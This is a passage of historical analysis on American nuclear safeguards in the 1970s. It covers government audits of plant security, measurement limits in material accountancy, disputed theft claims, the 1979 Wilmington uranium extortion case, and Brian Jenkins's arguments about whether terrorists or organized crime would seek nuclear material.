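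If Israel did get the uranium, its government took it, probably with help from inside the company, and a better fence would not have stopped the theft. The case is therefore poor evidence about terrorists, but much better evidence that the accounting was weak. Over about eight years, the plant lost a large amount of bomb-usable uranium before the government established how much, and people who have studied the files for decades still disagree about whether it was stolen or lost as waste.

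The loss did convince the AEC that the material's price was not enough to ensure its protection. The agency decided to set definite requirements for its licensees, and the first physical protection standards took effect in July 1970. They applied to plants that held more than 5 kilograms of certain kinds of uranium or plutonium.

### GAO tries the locks

By March 1973 the AEC had authorized 592 organizations to hold special nuclear material, and 95 of them had to follow its protection rules. The other 497 held less than 5 kilograms, or material the AEC did not consider strategically important. They only had to take normal precautions against radiation.

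GAO picked three private plants that worked under both AEC licenses and AEC contracts, because such plants had to meet both sets of requirements. Its auditors visited the plants, which GAO did not name publicly, between May and August 1972. They looked at the guards, physical barriers, detection devices and plans for responding to a theft, and judged whether the whole system could prevent or detect a theft. They thought the material was reasonably well protected at one plant, though some improvement was needed, and found it inadequately protected at the other two.

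The auditors described one of these two, "licensee A", in detail. Only one guard was on duty at a time. He patrolled the same route at the same times, and from his post he could not see about 80 percent of the main plant area. The auditors counted 13 weaknesses in the fence, including a lock that opened when pulled. One storage building was made of thin steel sheets. The auditors removed five of the screws from a panel within a minute using an adjustable wrench, and made a 19-inch cut in a sample of the steel in 30 seconds using ordinary tin cutters. In another building, one man got into a cage of nuclear material in about five seconds without tools. The door alarms only switched on red lights on the roofs, and the guard could see just one of the alarmed doors from his shack. He could call for help by telephone, but every line ran through one exposed cable.

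AEC inspectors reported in September 1971 that the same plant was complying with the regulations. In June 1972 the AEC's security division rated most features of the plant "good" and wrote that its measures "meet or exceed AEC requirements". GAO told AEC officials that month what it was finding, and the AEC sent another team in July. These inspectors described poorly supervised guards, a weak fence and broken locks, but found only two violations. They noted that several of the faults GAO had pointed out broke no rule.

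Part of the reason was that the rules were vague about what counted as protection. The AEC explained that it had not counted the fence as part of the security system or the door alarms as security alarms. A plant needed either patrols or alarms, and this one had patrols. But the AEC also conceded that the storage arrangements had fallen short of its standards. It suggested that conditions might have changed between the visits, and said that if they had not, its inspectors should have cited the plant. So lenient inspection was probably part of the reason too.

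GAO's findings show that the AEC could not rely on its own inspection reports, since a plant with walls that a visitor could unscrew could still be rated "good". But GAO's sample was only three of 95 plants, not chosen at random, so nobody could infer from it that two-thirds of American plants had poor security. An AEC task force had already recommended a stronger protection program, clearer rules and tighter control over access in September 1971. GAO found that the commission had been slow to act on this advice.

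GAO's main recommendation was that the AEC define what a protection system must be able to do. In 1973 the commission set the objective that nobody should be able to steal the most important material except by a "significant armed attack". GAO replied that a plant's owner could not design for this without knowing what "significant" meant. One industry organization similarly objected to excessive measures against "an unnamed and ill-defined threat".

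### The Rosenbaum Report

The AEC commissioned its own study, which David Rosenbaum and several co-authors completed in April 1974. Its formal title was the Special Safeguards Study, but people generally called it the Rosenbaum Report. Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut made it public by placing it in the Congressional Record. He was a member of the Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974), which was then working on the bill to break up the AEC.

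The AEC had recently tightened its regulations in response to earlier criticism, including GAO's. Rosenbaum's group considered the new rules inadequate and called for "immediate steps" to greatly strengthen protection. The passage appears in *NRDC Statement Before the Subcommittee on Energy and the Environment* (Tamplin and Cochran, 1976), testimony for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that opposed plutonium recycle. In September 1974 the AEC asked Congress for more money, some of it to protect material in transit. Congress went further in the act that abolished the AEC, ordering the new NRC to spend a year studying safeguards and whether the country needed a federal security agency for nuclear material.

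Rosenbaum's group also supplied the figure that GAO had found missing, by assuming a "maximum credible threat" of 15 highly trained men, up to three of whom might already work at the plant. This was a judgement about what attackers might do, so plant inspections could not confirm it. If it was even roughly right, the existing defences were far too weak. Tamplin and Cochran pointed out in 1976 that the regulations still required only two armed guards, either of whom might belong to the gang.

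The NRC's staff later produced a lower estimate for the *Security Agency Study* (1976), which Congress had ordered. They reviewed 19 earlier studies and held nine interviews with analysts from the FBI, the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the police. According to a draft that Tamplin and Cochran obtained, the consensus was that an outside group would probably have six to eight members and very likely no more than 12. Two or three employees might conspire inside a plant.

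The US Marshals Service, one of the NRC's consultants, observed private guards at selected nuclear facilities and reported in October 1975 that their image of security too often had "little substance behind it". According to Tamplin and Cochran, NRC staff defended the two-guard standard at a public meeting in February 1976. The staff thought two guards could overcome two attackers and hold off as many as ten until help came, provided that the attackers carried only small weapons such as pistols. The two witnesses were arguing a case and chose their quotations to support it, but they also presented an internal NRC memorandum expressing concern.

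### The review of 15 sites in 1976

On 19 January 1976 Carl Builder, the director of the NRC's safeguards division, wrote that he could not say whether current safeguards were adequate. He was concerned that "some or even many" licensed plants might fail against even the lowest threat level the NRC was considering for plutonium recycle. That level was one dishonest employee or three outside attackers.

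The NRC began a special review of its licensees the same month, and ERDA joined in March. NRC and ERDA's *Joint ERDA-NRC Task Force on Safeguards* (1977), for which Builder directed the work, gives the results. The reviewers examined 13 licensees with 15 sites, all holding significant amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. They tested each site against an employee in any position who acted alone, and against three well-trained outsiders with legally obtainable weapons, who might have the help or knowledge of one employee. This was far milder than what Rosenbaum and the NRC's analysts had assumed:

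| Estimate | Outside attackers | Employees involved |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenbaum Report, 1974 | 15, including any employees | Up to 3 |
| Draft of the NRC study, 1976 | 6 to 8, very likely no more than 12 | 2 or 3 |
| NRC and ERDA review, 1976 | 3 | 1 |

By July 1976 the reviewers judged eight of the 15 sites adequate against both the lone employee and the three armed outsiders. Four more could stop only the employee, one could stop only the outsiders, and two could stop neither. More sites could therefore stop the employee (12) than the outsiders (nine). The most common shortcomings were in controlling access to the material, searching people as they left, and responding to an attack.

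Apparently none of the 15 sites would have passed outright on the first visits. The reviewers wrote that every site had needed improvements before they could be confident about it, and that eight were "now" adequate. By that time the NRC had begun imposing extra license conditions, and some firms were making changes voluntarily. The result usually quoted, eight out of 15, therefore makes the industry look better than it was when the visits began.

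The reviewers also found that licensees generally complied with NRC regulations. GAO had found four years earlier that a plant could comply and still have inadequate security. The reviewers said that nobody had ever told the firms what size of attack they had to defeat, so a firm could meet the regulations and still be unable to stop three armed men.

For comparison, the team visited three of ERDA's own sites. The sites were more than adequate against outsiders without inside help, but could not reliably stop outsiders who used an employee's knowledge to get in quietly. One could not reliably prevent an employee from taking a significant amount of nuclear material. After ERDA made short-term repairs, the reviewers considered all three adequate. Private ownership evidently did not explain all the weaknesses, although three sites are again too few for a fair comparison.

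Nearly all of these findings concerned an industry that had not begun to recycle plutonium. OTA's *Description of Safeguards Technology and Procedures* estimates that private plants held less than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium. At the end of 1975 they also held about 33,400 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched above 80 percent, most of it government property for national security programs. The weaknesses were therefore already a problem, regardless of the inflated forecasts of reactor growth. They also made it harder to trust assurances that someone would work out security for a much larger industry later.

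#### What an audit could not tell the NRC

The task force had "no evidence" of an imminent threat to steal bomb material. It knew of no person or group that appeared to be planning a theft, and no black market that would make one profitable. This does not contradict its findings about the plants, because inspections can reveal weak security but not whether anyone intends to exploit it. To judge intent, the NRC had to turn to the record of terrorists and criminals, and the task force doubted how far that record applied to nuclear theft. Groups of more than six made up only a few percent of the cases in it.

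The choice of a threat level depended partly on how cautious the country wanted to be. The task force thought plants should be able to withstand conspiracies among employees and "determined violent assaults" by outsiders. It said it based this on prudence, not on any sign of an attack. It also admitted that almost any institution in the country would be vulnerable to groups much larger than six with weapons much heavier than automatic rifles. Several licensees told the task force that they would consider giving up the material if they had to defend against violent assaults, which some of them regarded as the government's job. The NRC later required stronger defences anyway.

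### GAO in 1977: material that nobody could account for

If a thief got past the guards and fences, material accountancy was supposed to reveal the loss. In May 1977 GAO sent Congress a classified report on both kinds of safeguards. *Commercial Nuclear Fuel Facilities Need Better Security* (Staats 1977) set out its findings in an unclassified digest. Elmer Staats, the comptroller general, headed GAO.

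The MUF, the gap between a plant's books and its measured inventory, could come from theft, other losses or measurement error, and the instruments of the 1970s were far from perfect. GAO reported errors ranging from plus or minus 0.1 percent to plus or minus 80 percent, depending on the measurement. Material held up in pipes, machinery and filters was especially hard to account for because it was still in the plant but nobody could weigh it. Since 1955 the MUF at major commercial plants had totaled thousands of kilograms. GAO noted that this did not necessarily mean loss or theft, but thought the size of the figure greatly weakened confidence in the system.

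GAO's *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For* (1978) reports that the MUF totals the NRC and the Department of Energy, ERDA's successor, published in August 1977 differed from those Congress and GAO had received earlier.

#### A worked example

Suppose that a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year and measures it with an error of 0.5 percent. That is quite good by the standards GAO described. The uncertainty is still

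1,000 kg × 0.005 = 5 kg,

which is the quantity at which the AEC's 1970 protection rules began to apply. An amount that the AEC thought worth guarding could disappear in the ordinary error of the books.

The calculation assumes that the error affects all the measurements in the same direction, as it would if a scale were set slightly wrong. If each batch had its own independent error, many of the errors would cancel out and the uncertainty for the year would be smaller. The uncertainty grows with the amount of material a plant handles. At the same percentage, a plant handling 10,000 kilograms would have an uncertainty of 50 kilograms.

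The managers have to decide how large a discrepancy should set off an alarm. Assume that the error varies from year to year on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 kilograms, and that a thief takes 5 kilograms over the year. The results for three possible alarm limits are:

| Alarm if more than this is missing | Chance of a false alarm in a year without theft | Chance of noticing a 5 kg theft |
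|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 2% | 16% |
| 5 kg | 16% | 50% |
| 2.5 kg | 31% | 69% |

With a limit of 10 kilograms, the plant seldom has a false alarm, but the theft will probably go undetected. Lowering the limit to 2.5 kilograms makes detection more likely than not, but causes a false alarm about every three years. If 15 such plants used the lower limit, the NRC would have between four and five false alarms a year to investigate. Each time, the plant might have to stop production, clean out the pipes and measure everything again. After a few false alarms, managers would be inclined to blame the instruments for any new alarm, and they would usually be right. Only better measurement can both increase the chance of detecting a theft and reduce false alarms.

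A thief who knew the limit could stay below it. OTA's description of safeguards included an annex on how much could be stolen within the limits of measurement error. The NRC's method also made theft easier to hide, because it checked the balance only for a plant as a whole, so an apparent gain in one workshop could offset a loss in another. GAO recommended checking each part of a plant separately, which would at least show where material had gone missing.

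#### Why GAO leaned on guards

Accountancy was also slow. GAO reported that enough material to make a weapon frequently went unaccounted for over periods of one to two months. At one of the plants it visited, significant quantities of plutonium had been missing from the books for about a month and a half. Neither the company nor the NRC could tell at first whether this was a clerical error, a bad measurement or a theft. The NRC eventually attributed it to plutonium in the pipes and machinery. Willrich and Taylor had estimated that building a bomb would take several weeks. By that estimate, if the plutonium had been stolen, the thieves could have finished a bomb before anybody was sure of the theft.

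GAO therefore concluded that physical security would have to become "increasingly responsible" for preventing theft. A search at the gate can catch an employee stealing material the same day, without requiring anyone to measure the uranium in a pipe to within half a percent. OTA likewise described accountancy mainly as a later check on whether the guards and other controls had worked, although it could also reveal a series of small thefts.

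But the guards had problems too. GAO visited three licensees and found alarms that nobody had tested properly, poor searches of staff, unclear instructions on where armed guards should stand, and no emergency lighting in some key areas. The NRC said the plants had since corrected all the violations. Most state laws let private guards shoot only when someone's life was in immediate danger, so a guard might have no clear right to fire at a thief who was leaving with plutonium. ERDA's guards did have that right. ERDA also required background checks on its contractors' employees, which the NRC did not yet require for licensees' employees. GAO found that one plant had hired a guard who used a false name and had been sentenced to 20 years for bank robbery.

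The sample was three plants, as in GAO's earlier visits. The findings about accountancy are more reliable, because they concerned the limits of the instruments and so applied to every plant that used them.

### James Conran's list of thefts

In all these reviews, officials said they knew of no theft of bomb material. James Conran, who had studied the safeguards regulations for the NRC, disputed this before a House subcommittee in July 1977, testifying that there had been successful thefts besides the suspected one at NUMEC, though "not always a large quantity, not always bomb-grade material". An internal NRC inquiry concluded in February 1978 that his testimony had left the public record unclear, and recommended that safeguards experts review his claims.

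The result was *Response to Recommendation from the OIA/OGC "Inquiry into the Testimony"* (Smith 1978), by the director of the NRC's safeguards office. Conran had drawn up two lists with 56 entries, which Smith's staff reduced to 51 by removing duplicates. Thirty of these, including threats, break-ins and suspicious incidents at power stations, did not involve nuclear material. The staff discounted 44 of the 51 because they were rumours or attempted swindles, did not involve special nuclear material, or concerned less than three grams.

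Some of the other cases on the list were real thefts of less dangerous material, which could not be used in a bomb without enrichment. In 1966 a rigger working at the Bradwell power station in England threw 20 natural uranium fuel elements over the fence to an accomplice, after a man in London had offered them "twenty quid". In 1970 someone took two drums of uranium concentrate from a plant in Wyoming and tried to sell it through the owner of a bookstore in Salt Lake City. Wolf called the 1979 North Carolina case the one certain nuclear theft to that date, but that is true only if one excludes thefts of such material.

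That left seven cases. The owner recovered the material in one, and investigators concluded that the material in two others had been buried as waste. The NRC could not determine what had happened in the other four. One was a fuel rod that disappeared at Chalk River in Canada. Another was a pair of fuel plates that disappeared from the National Lead Company in New York over a weekend in January 1968, after an inspector left them wrapped on his desk. The rod and the plates each contained only a fraction of the material needed for a bomb. The last two cases were large inventory differences from the 1960s, at NUMEC and at a fuel plant in Erwin, Tennessee. Smith could say only that there was "no conclusive evidence" that a significant diversion "either did or did not take place" at these two plants.

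The NRC was judging its own record and had an interest in a reassuring answer. Smith also acknowledged that the files might be incomplete. But Conran did not reply to two requests for further information, and the staff published his claims alongside what they had found about each one. For example, Conran wrote that a "known active criminal" had infiltrated the guard force at Kerr-McGee, a company with a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, in 1975. The NRC found that the man had worked there under an alias for about ten weeks in 1974, mostly in training, and had resigned when the company became suspicious. He was arrested over an attempted robbery 16 months later. He may well be the bank robber in GAO's report, which places the arrest during his employment.

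Smith's analysis showed that most of the items on Conran's list were not evidence that people were stealing bomb material, but it could not rule out theft as the cause of the two large inventory differences. At NUMEC, even the AEC's inventory and the FBI's inquiries had failed to establish where the uranium went.

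## What the record of terrorist behaviour suggested

In 1976 government reviewers found American plants that three armed outsiders could have robbed, but officials knew of no group that had tried. Jenkins (1975) had already offered a partial explanation in *Will terrorists go nuclear?*, arguing that terrorists had little use for mass destruction. He gave the paper as testimony to a California State Assembly committee in November 1975 and returned to the subject in 1976, 1977 and 1979.

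### Jenkins's argument

Most terrorist groups of the time were small and weak, and they used shocking violence to make the public overestimate them. Jenkins argued that their power lay in spreading fear, which brought publicity for their cause. Spreading fear does not take many deaths. The Office of Technology Assessment guessed that more people remembered a recent hijacking by Croatian extremists, in which nobody on the airliner died, than the bomb with which anti-Castro Cubans had killed 73 people on another airliner. The best-known statement of the idea is "Terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". Jenkins (1977) used it in a speech, *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism*, though Miller, in *Catastrophe Update*, dates it to 1975.

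Mass killing could also harm the group that did it. Sympathizers might desert, and the public would support a severe crackdown. Members might quarrel over the plan, and any one of them could then betray it. Betrayal would be a greater risk in a nuclear plot than in an ordinary bombing, because the plot would need more people for longer. OTA cites two youths in Chicago who planned in 1972 to poison the city's drinking water. The police learned of the plan from someone the youths had tried to recruit.

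The argument depends most on the claim that terrorists had been holding back. Jenkins observed that they had not done all they could without nuclear weapons. OTA thought that several large groups could have used ordinary explosives, if nothing else, to kill hundreds or even thousands of people had they wanted to. If so, something other than the lack of a nuclear bomb kept death tolls low, and easier access to plutonium would not by itself raise them.

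A nuclear action did offer terrorists the fear attached to the word "nuclear." A group could get much of that effect from a hoax, from seizing a reactor, or even from a failed attack on one, without the trouble and risk of stealing plutonium and building a bomb. Jenkins therefore expected hoaxes, seizures and threats, and ranked a detonation as the least likely danger. He also doubted that terrorists would scatter radioactive material, because they wanted immediate, visible results and many of the victims would fall ill only years later, perhaps after the group had won or lost.

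Jenkins nevertheless supported safeguards, because he might be wrong about the terrorists and the consequences would then be too serious to risk. In 1975 he urged the government to develop safeguards while there was still time, and in 1977 he favoured heavy security and a "Go Slow" approach to plutonium fuel. This was close to what Taylor wanted.

### The death tolls

RAND's chronology gave OTA 861 incidents of international terrorism between 1968 and October 1976. Most of them killed nobody:

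| Deaths in the incident | Incidents | Share of all incidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 683 | 79% |
| One | 95 | 11% |
| Two | 26 | 3% |
| Three or more | 57 | 7% |

About 2 percent of the incidents killed ten or more people, and many of those deaths came in shoot-outs with security forces. Looking further back, OTA found that no terrorist incident in fifty years had killed more than 150 people. The deadliest was the 1925 bombing of a cathedral in Sofia, which killed 128. Jenkins later estimated that the blast from a small, crude nuclear device in the middle of New York could kill between 10,000 and 20,000 people, roughly a hundred times as many as the Sofia bombing.

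These figures show that terrorists rarely killed on a large scale, but they are weaker evidence of why. OTA left out wars, guerrilla raids and mass executions by revolutionaries, so some of the apparent restraint comes from the definition of terrorism. The claim that the groups could have killed many more people was also a judgement. Jenkins himself wrote in 1979 that others had exaggerated how easy it was to murder thousands. To the extent that he was right, the low tolls reflect difficulty as well as choice.

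The absence of any nuclear attempt is harder still to interpret. Suppose that attempts happen at random, at a steady average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *t* years is then e^(−*rt*). For the roughly 30 years from Hiroshima to the mid-1970s, this gives:

- 5 percent, if the true rate is one attempt every 10 years;
- 37 percent, if it is one every 30 years;
- 55 percent, if it is one every 50 years.

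Thirty years without an attempt were therefore good evidence against a rate of one per decade, but hardly any evidence against one or two in a lifetime. International terrorism on the modern scale was also only about nine years old, and even at one attempt per decade, there would be a 41 percent chance of seeing none in that time. Nobody expected the rate to stay steady if industry began to ship plutonium by the ton.

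Jenkins and OTA agreed on nearly all of this, but their judgements should not be counted as independent, because RAND was one of OTA's contractors. Jenkins probably wrote much of OTA's appendix on non-state adversaries. Several of its passages match his May 1977 speech almost word for word, and it also reports what police officials had told him in private.

### How Jenkins's confidence changed

According to RAND's summary of *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (Jenkins, 1976), mass casualties "do not serve the terrorists' goals", and low-level incidents and hoaxes would probably cause more inconvenience and political trouble than danger. Jenkins expected the risk of a serious incident to grow much more slowly, as nuclear plants multiplied and technical knowledge spread, which left time to develop better safeguards.

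In his speech of May 1977, Jenkins said that mass casualties "simply may not serve" those goals. He described the debate as theological because there was so little direct evidence. The "Apocalypticians" believed that if something bad can be done, someone bad will do it, and they took every theft or act of sabotage as a sign of worse to come. Disbelievers pointed to 30 years without a serious incident. Jenkins called himself a "prudent agnostic". He thought an analyst could list the groups that might act and describe their capabilities, but could not confidently predict whether any of them would decide to do it.

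The record had changed by the time Jenkins wrote *The Consequences of Nuclear Terrorism* (1979). In 1978 an explosion in a Beirut apartment building killed 121 people, and an arson fire in an Iranian theatre killed more than 400, little more than a year after OTA had stated that no incident had killed more than 150. Guerrillas in Rhodesia had also shot down two airliners with missiles. Jenkins cautioned that the Beirut explosion might have been an accident in a stored arsenal. No group had claimed the fire in Iran, which suggested to him that terrorists still did not want to take credit for mass murder. But he now wrote that the constraint on the scale of violence "may erode somewhat", and that the 1980s might bring occasional attacks with several hundred dead.

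He still believed in the constraint, which he called political and "self-imposed". But Blair and Brewer (1977) had already remarked in *The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs* that nobody could feel comfortable when the level of terrorism depended more on the terrorists' self-restraint than on anything governments did.

The 1979 paper was gloomy partly because of its assignment. The CIA and the Defense Department had commissioned it for a colloquium on the spread of nuclear weapons, and Jenkins was to presume that a serious act of nuclear terrorism had already happened. In 1985, however, he called the possibility that terrorists would get nuclear weapons "greatly exaggerated", the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. Other analysts revised his thesis mostly because of later attacks.

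### Incidents at American nuclear sites

Between 1969 and 1975 the AEC and then ERDA recorded 288 threats or violent incidents at American sites connected with nuclear work. *The Non-State Adversary* divides them as follows:

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Bomb threats | 240 |
| Arson, attempted arson and suspicious fires | 22 |
| Bombings and attempted bombings | 14 |
| Forced entry and other breaches of security | 12 |
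| Total | 288 |

Five out of six incidents were only threats, and many of the rest had little to do with nuclear energy. Most of the arson cases were in office buildings where the AEC rented space or at university laboratories, ten of them at one laboratory in Berkeley. One of the bombs went off at a high school in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and OTA could see no reason for counting it except that the government had research facilities nearby.

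The most expensive case was a fire in November 1971 at the Indian Point power station in New York, which caused $10 million in damage but did not affect the reactor. A letter to the New York Times attributed the fire to "Indian Point guerrillas" and implied an environmental motive. The arsonist was a former employee who was receiving psychiatric treatment.

The government's list was incomplete. It started in 1969, although there must have been earlier incidents, and it included only one of several bomb threats at an Illinois plant in 1974. It also left out a 1971 incident at the Vermont Yankee plant in which an intruder reportedly wounded a night watchman, the only known casualty. These gaps probably do not matter much, because a serious attempt to steal bomb material would have been much harder to overlook than a telephone threat. The list's compilers knew of only one possible diversion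 of plutonium, a minute quantity from the Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma in 1974.

More serious incidents occurred abroad, and several fit Jenkins's account well. In March 1973 fifteen members of an Argentine guerrilla group overpowered the guards at a nuclear power station under construction. They painted slogans on the walls, raised their flag, took some weapons and left the plant undamaged. In May 1975 a caller warned everyone to leave a reactor site at Fessenheim in France shortly before two bombs exploded there. The reactor did not yet contain fuel. In November 1976 somebody left 44 pounds of dynamite beside a Swedish nuclear station and sent a newspaper a note saying where it was. The people responsible all wanted to be noticed, and at least those in the last two cases took some trouble not to kill anyone.

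Jenkins expected such incidents to increase in proportion to the industry, but saw no basis for predicting that they would escalate. OTA trusted the record less because it came from a period with relatively few reactors and little commercial traffic in plutonium. It could not show how people would behave once there was much more to steal.

### The hoaxes

OTA separately counted nuclear hoaxes, which it defined as threats to set off a nuclear explosive or spread radioactive material, made by someone who lacked the means or the determination to do it. There were 38 between 1970 and 1976, and the officials who assessed them found none credible.

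In October 1970, the police in Orlando, Florida, received a note threatening to destroy the city with a hydrogen bomb. The writer, a tenth-grade student, enclosed a diagram and demanded $1 million and safe passage out of the country within 24 hours. Other hoaxers demanded political concessions, or as much as $40 million, and some only issued a warning. A few sent drawings that experts could easily dismiss, but none sent a sample of nuclear material.

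Jenkins had predicted that terrorists would find a hoax attractive. Hoaxes were common, but they are weaker evidence for his prediction than they first appear. Many of the messages were confused or bizarre, and several of the people the police identified had a history of serious mental illness. OTA concluded that nuclear threats appealed more to disturbed individuals than to people with political or criminal motives. No American hoaxer had managed to use the press to spread alarm. The organized groups Jenkins was writing about had apparently not yet seen the advantages he described.

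It was also unclear how many hoaxers would have used a real weapon. Plenty of people made false bomb threats even though dynamite was easy to get, which suggests that many of them only wanted to make a threat. OTA worried about one exception, the "Alphabet Bomber", who killed three people at Los Angeles airport in August 1974. He too was psychotic, but he was technically able, and he had the ingredients for nerve gas when the police arrested him.

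### A theft for ransom: Wilmington, 1979

The closest thing to a real test of nuclear extortion involved a temporary worker who wanted money. On Friday 26 January 1979 he finished his day shift at General Electric's fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, and returned late that evening with the night shift. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE Circular No. 79-08, Attempted Extortion* (1979), he allegedly showed a Florida driver's license at the gate, took two five-gallon cans of uranium oxide powder, wheeled them to his car and drove out just before midnight, about an hour after he arrived. The license had a blue background like that of the badge he thought he needed.

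On Monday morning the plant's general manager found a letter and a sample of the powder at his office door. The writer demanded $100,000 in cash by Thursday, or he would send samples to newspaper editors, senators and the leaders of anti-nuclear groups. If that did not work, he would scatter powder through a large city and demand another $100,000. A second vial turned up on Wednesday at the local newspaper, whose editor gave it to the FBI, according to The Press' *F.B.I. thwarts uranium plot* (1979).

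The FBI arrested David Dale, 39, on the day of the deadline and found the uranium in a field about 8 kilometres from the plant. Wolf explains that prosecutors used the extortion laws because these allowed a longer sentence than the ten years they could expect for nuclear theft. Dale received 15 years.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Dale took 66 kilograms of uranium enriched to 2.6 percent, ordinary reactor fuel that he could not have made into a bomb without an enrichment plant. The powder was not very poisonous either. A commission spokesman said a person would have to stay in a visible cloud of it for about ten minutes to be injured.

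So the threat relied much more on the public's fear of uranium than on any power to do harm, roughly as Jenkins had predicted. But unlike any of the 38 hoaxers, Dale proved he had the material, by providing a sample and the serial numbers of the cans. OTA had noted that people who really hold a kidnap victim or a stolen painting usually offer proof. Dale was also an insider who had stolen real material, as the auditors had feared somebody would.

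Hendry (1980) writes in *Safeguards System Response in an Actual Uranium Diversion Incident* that General Electric had noticed the loss and begun to investigate before the letter arrived. Hendry worked for the company, but the commission agreed that the accounting system had identified the missing cans. Counting numbered cans is much easier than measuring powder in pipes. The commission also found that the plant had broken no rules, so compliance had again not been enough to prevent a loss.

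### Why extortion puzzled analysts

Dale's demand was one that an ordinary kidnapper might have made. Terrorists had already won ransoms and the release of prisoners by seizing hostages, and OTA saw little reason for them to build a nuclear bomb to get the same things. A group that really had one would presumably ask for much more. The difficulty was to think of something large that the bomb could actually secure. Jenkins and OTA went through the possibilities:

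| Demand | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A few million dollars or a few prisoners | Easier methods had often worked |
| Billions of dollars | The group could not easily collect it, even if a government paid |
| A lasting change of national policy | The group would have to keep up the threat without discovery or betrayal |
| A homeland | The government could later retaliate against the people living there |
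| Control of the state | The plotters would have to come into the open |
| More nuclear weapons | No government could realistically be expected to agree |

Jenkins described the underlying problem in 1979. If the terrorists keep the bomb after the government gives in, the government is still under threat and has gained little. If they hand it over, they cannot enforce the bargain. A kidnapper can partly escape this problem by trading a hostage for cash or a flight abroad, which are hard to take back. But a new policy or a new state takes years to establish, and the government can stop once the danger has passed.

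The problem is smaller when a group only wants to prevent something. OTA suggested that Palestinian leftists with a credible bomb might have deterred Syria from invading Lebanon. Jenkins thought the Palestinians could benefit from merely possessing a bomb, because they had political organizations, a population behind them and international recognition. Other groups would have to use the bomb or threaten to use it.

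He also came to take the smaller demands more seriously. In 1979 he wrote that terrorists whom a government had repeatedly refused might use a nuclear threat to free their comrades, and add a ransom of several million dollars to recover their costs. They might also demand humiliating speeches on television to show who was in charge. But in the same paper he said that threatening thousands of people to free a handful of prisoners seemed out of proportion.

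Blair and Brewer reached a similar view by comparing what terrorists could gain from using a nuclear weapon with what they could gain from threatening to use one. A threat could bring a group fear, publicity, concessions and better morale. An explosion might punish an enemy, but it could also destroy institutions the group hoped to take over. They recognised that this drawback would matter much less to terrorists attacking a foreign country, who might not care what they destroyed there. A government that secretly used terrorists to fight its wars might also gain more from an explosion than from a threat.

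All of this reasoning was untested, as OTA admitted when it called for a systematic study of nuclear blackmail. It also assumed that a group would think the problem through before acting. Jenkins allowed that terrorists might acquire a weapon first and decide what to use it for later. In that case, the problem of what to demand would not prevent the theft, and might only make the negotiations harder.

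### Would organized crime take part?

Criminals had a clearer motive than terrorists. In the United States, organized crime chiefly meant the Mafia families. Outside estimates put their yearly revenue at around $50 billion. Writers on the subject agreed that the families had the skill, patience and connections to steal nuclear material, but disagreed about whether they would want to.

L. Douglas DeNike, who also contributed to OTA's study, thought organized criminals might use stolen nuclear material themselves. In a 1974 article he imagined gangsters with plutonium or radioactive waste demanding that the federal government leave their business alone, and threatening to make Washington uninhabitable if it refused. The MITRE Corporation's 1975 study of threats to licensed nuclear plants, seven of whose twelve authors were former FBI officials, said instead that there was "little question"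 that members of organized crime would steal the material for another party if the price was high enough. The study did not expect public outrage to deter them.

Jenkins answered that organized crime was "a conservative, service-oriented industry". It made steady profits from gambling, prostitution and narcotics, and it relied on a public that tolerated these or did not care. For the same reason, American gangs had avoided kidnapping people for huge ransoms. The government would see a nuclear theft as an attack on the nation, and its response could destroy the whole business. Police officials also told Jenkins that such a theft would bring "too much heat".

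In 1969 the AEC had hired a firm, Wright, Long & Company, to look into the question. The firm had little hope of interviewing the Mafia, so it asked police chiefs instead. One of the investigators reported that the Mafia seemed more interested in cigarettes and television sets than in uranium and plutonium. He added that 12 of the 735 people on a list of supposed members owned or had owned trucking firms, and that a foreign ruler might conceivably offer a racketeer a deal for enriched uranium.

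Jenkins's reply is strong against DeNike. A gang that threatened to make Washington uninhabitable would be challenging the state for power, which organized crime had never tried to do. Even Willrich and Taylor, who thought a nuclear threat might put a gang beyond the reach of the police, doubted that the gang would survive the crisis if the threat failed. The reply is weaker against MITRE. A thief who steals to order does not have to threaten anybody and might hope that nobody would trace the theft to him. Jenkins found trafficking "somewhat easier to imagine" than blackmail, although he thought the authorities' reaction would deter traffickers too.

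The main question, then, was whether there would be buyers. James Lovett, another sceptic whom OTA quotes, thought that organized crime would divert nuclear material only if somebody was willing to pay for it. Even analysts who expected the Mafia to avoid the theft could imagine it acting as a broker if a world market developed. The only hint of such a market was in India, where police in 1974 broke up a ring that was smuggling uranium through Nepal to Hong Kong. That uranium was not bomb material, and the press accounts were sketchy. A large trade in plutonium fuel might have created more buyers, so whether a market developed depended partly on the decision about recycling plutonium.

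### Objections at the time

One of several objections Jenkins raised to his own argument was that his evidence came from the groups that existed in the 1970s. In 1967, before the rise in international terrorism, a panel advising the AEC had named terrorists as a possible threat to nuclear programs without explaining whom it had in mind. Within ten years such groups had become a serious problem. The next ten years might produce other kinds of group, and Jenkins speculated about fanatical opponents of nuclear power and ruined employees of an industry the government had closed.

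OTA saw the main protection in the fact that the people most willing to kill on a huge scale were usually the least able to do it. Large organizations had the skills and money for a nuclear plot but risked losing supporters, while isolated fanatics, who didn't have that worry, seldom had the means. OTA warned that easier theft would weaken this protection by reducing the ability a fanatic needed. That warning is perhaps the best reply to anyone who took Jenkins's work as grounds for relaxing security, since the pattern he described held partly because the material was hard to get.

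Desperation could also weaken restraint in an established group, because the usual reasons for holding back matter less to people who expect to lose everything. Jenkins compared such a group to the Secret Army Organization, the French settlers' underground in Algeria, which committed and planned desperate acts of terrorism as it faced defeat in 1962. He also thought restraint might fail among terrorists who saw their enemies as less than human, who expected the end of the world, or whom a long campaign had brutalized.

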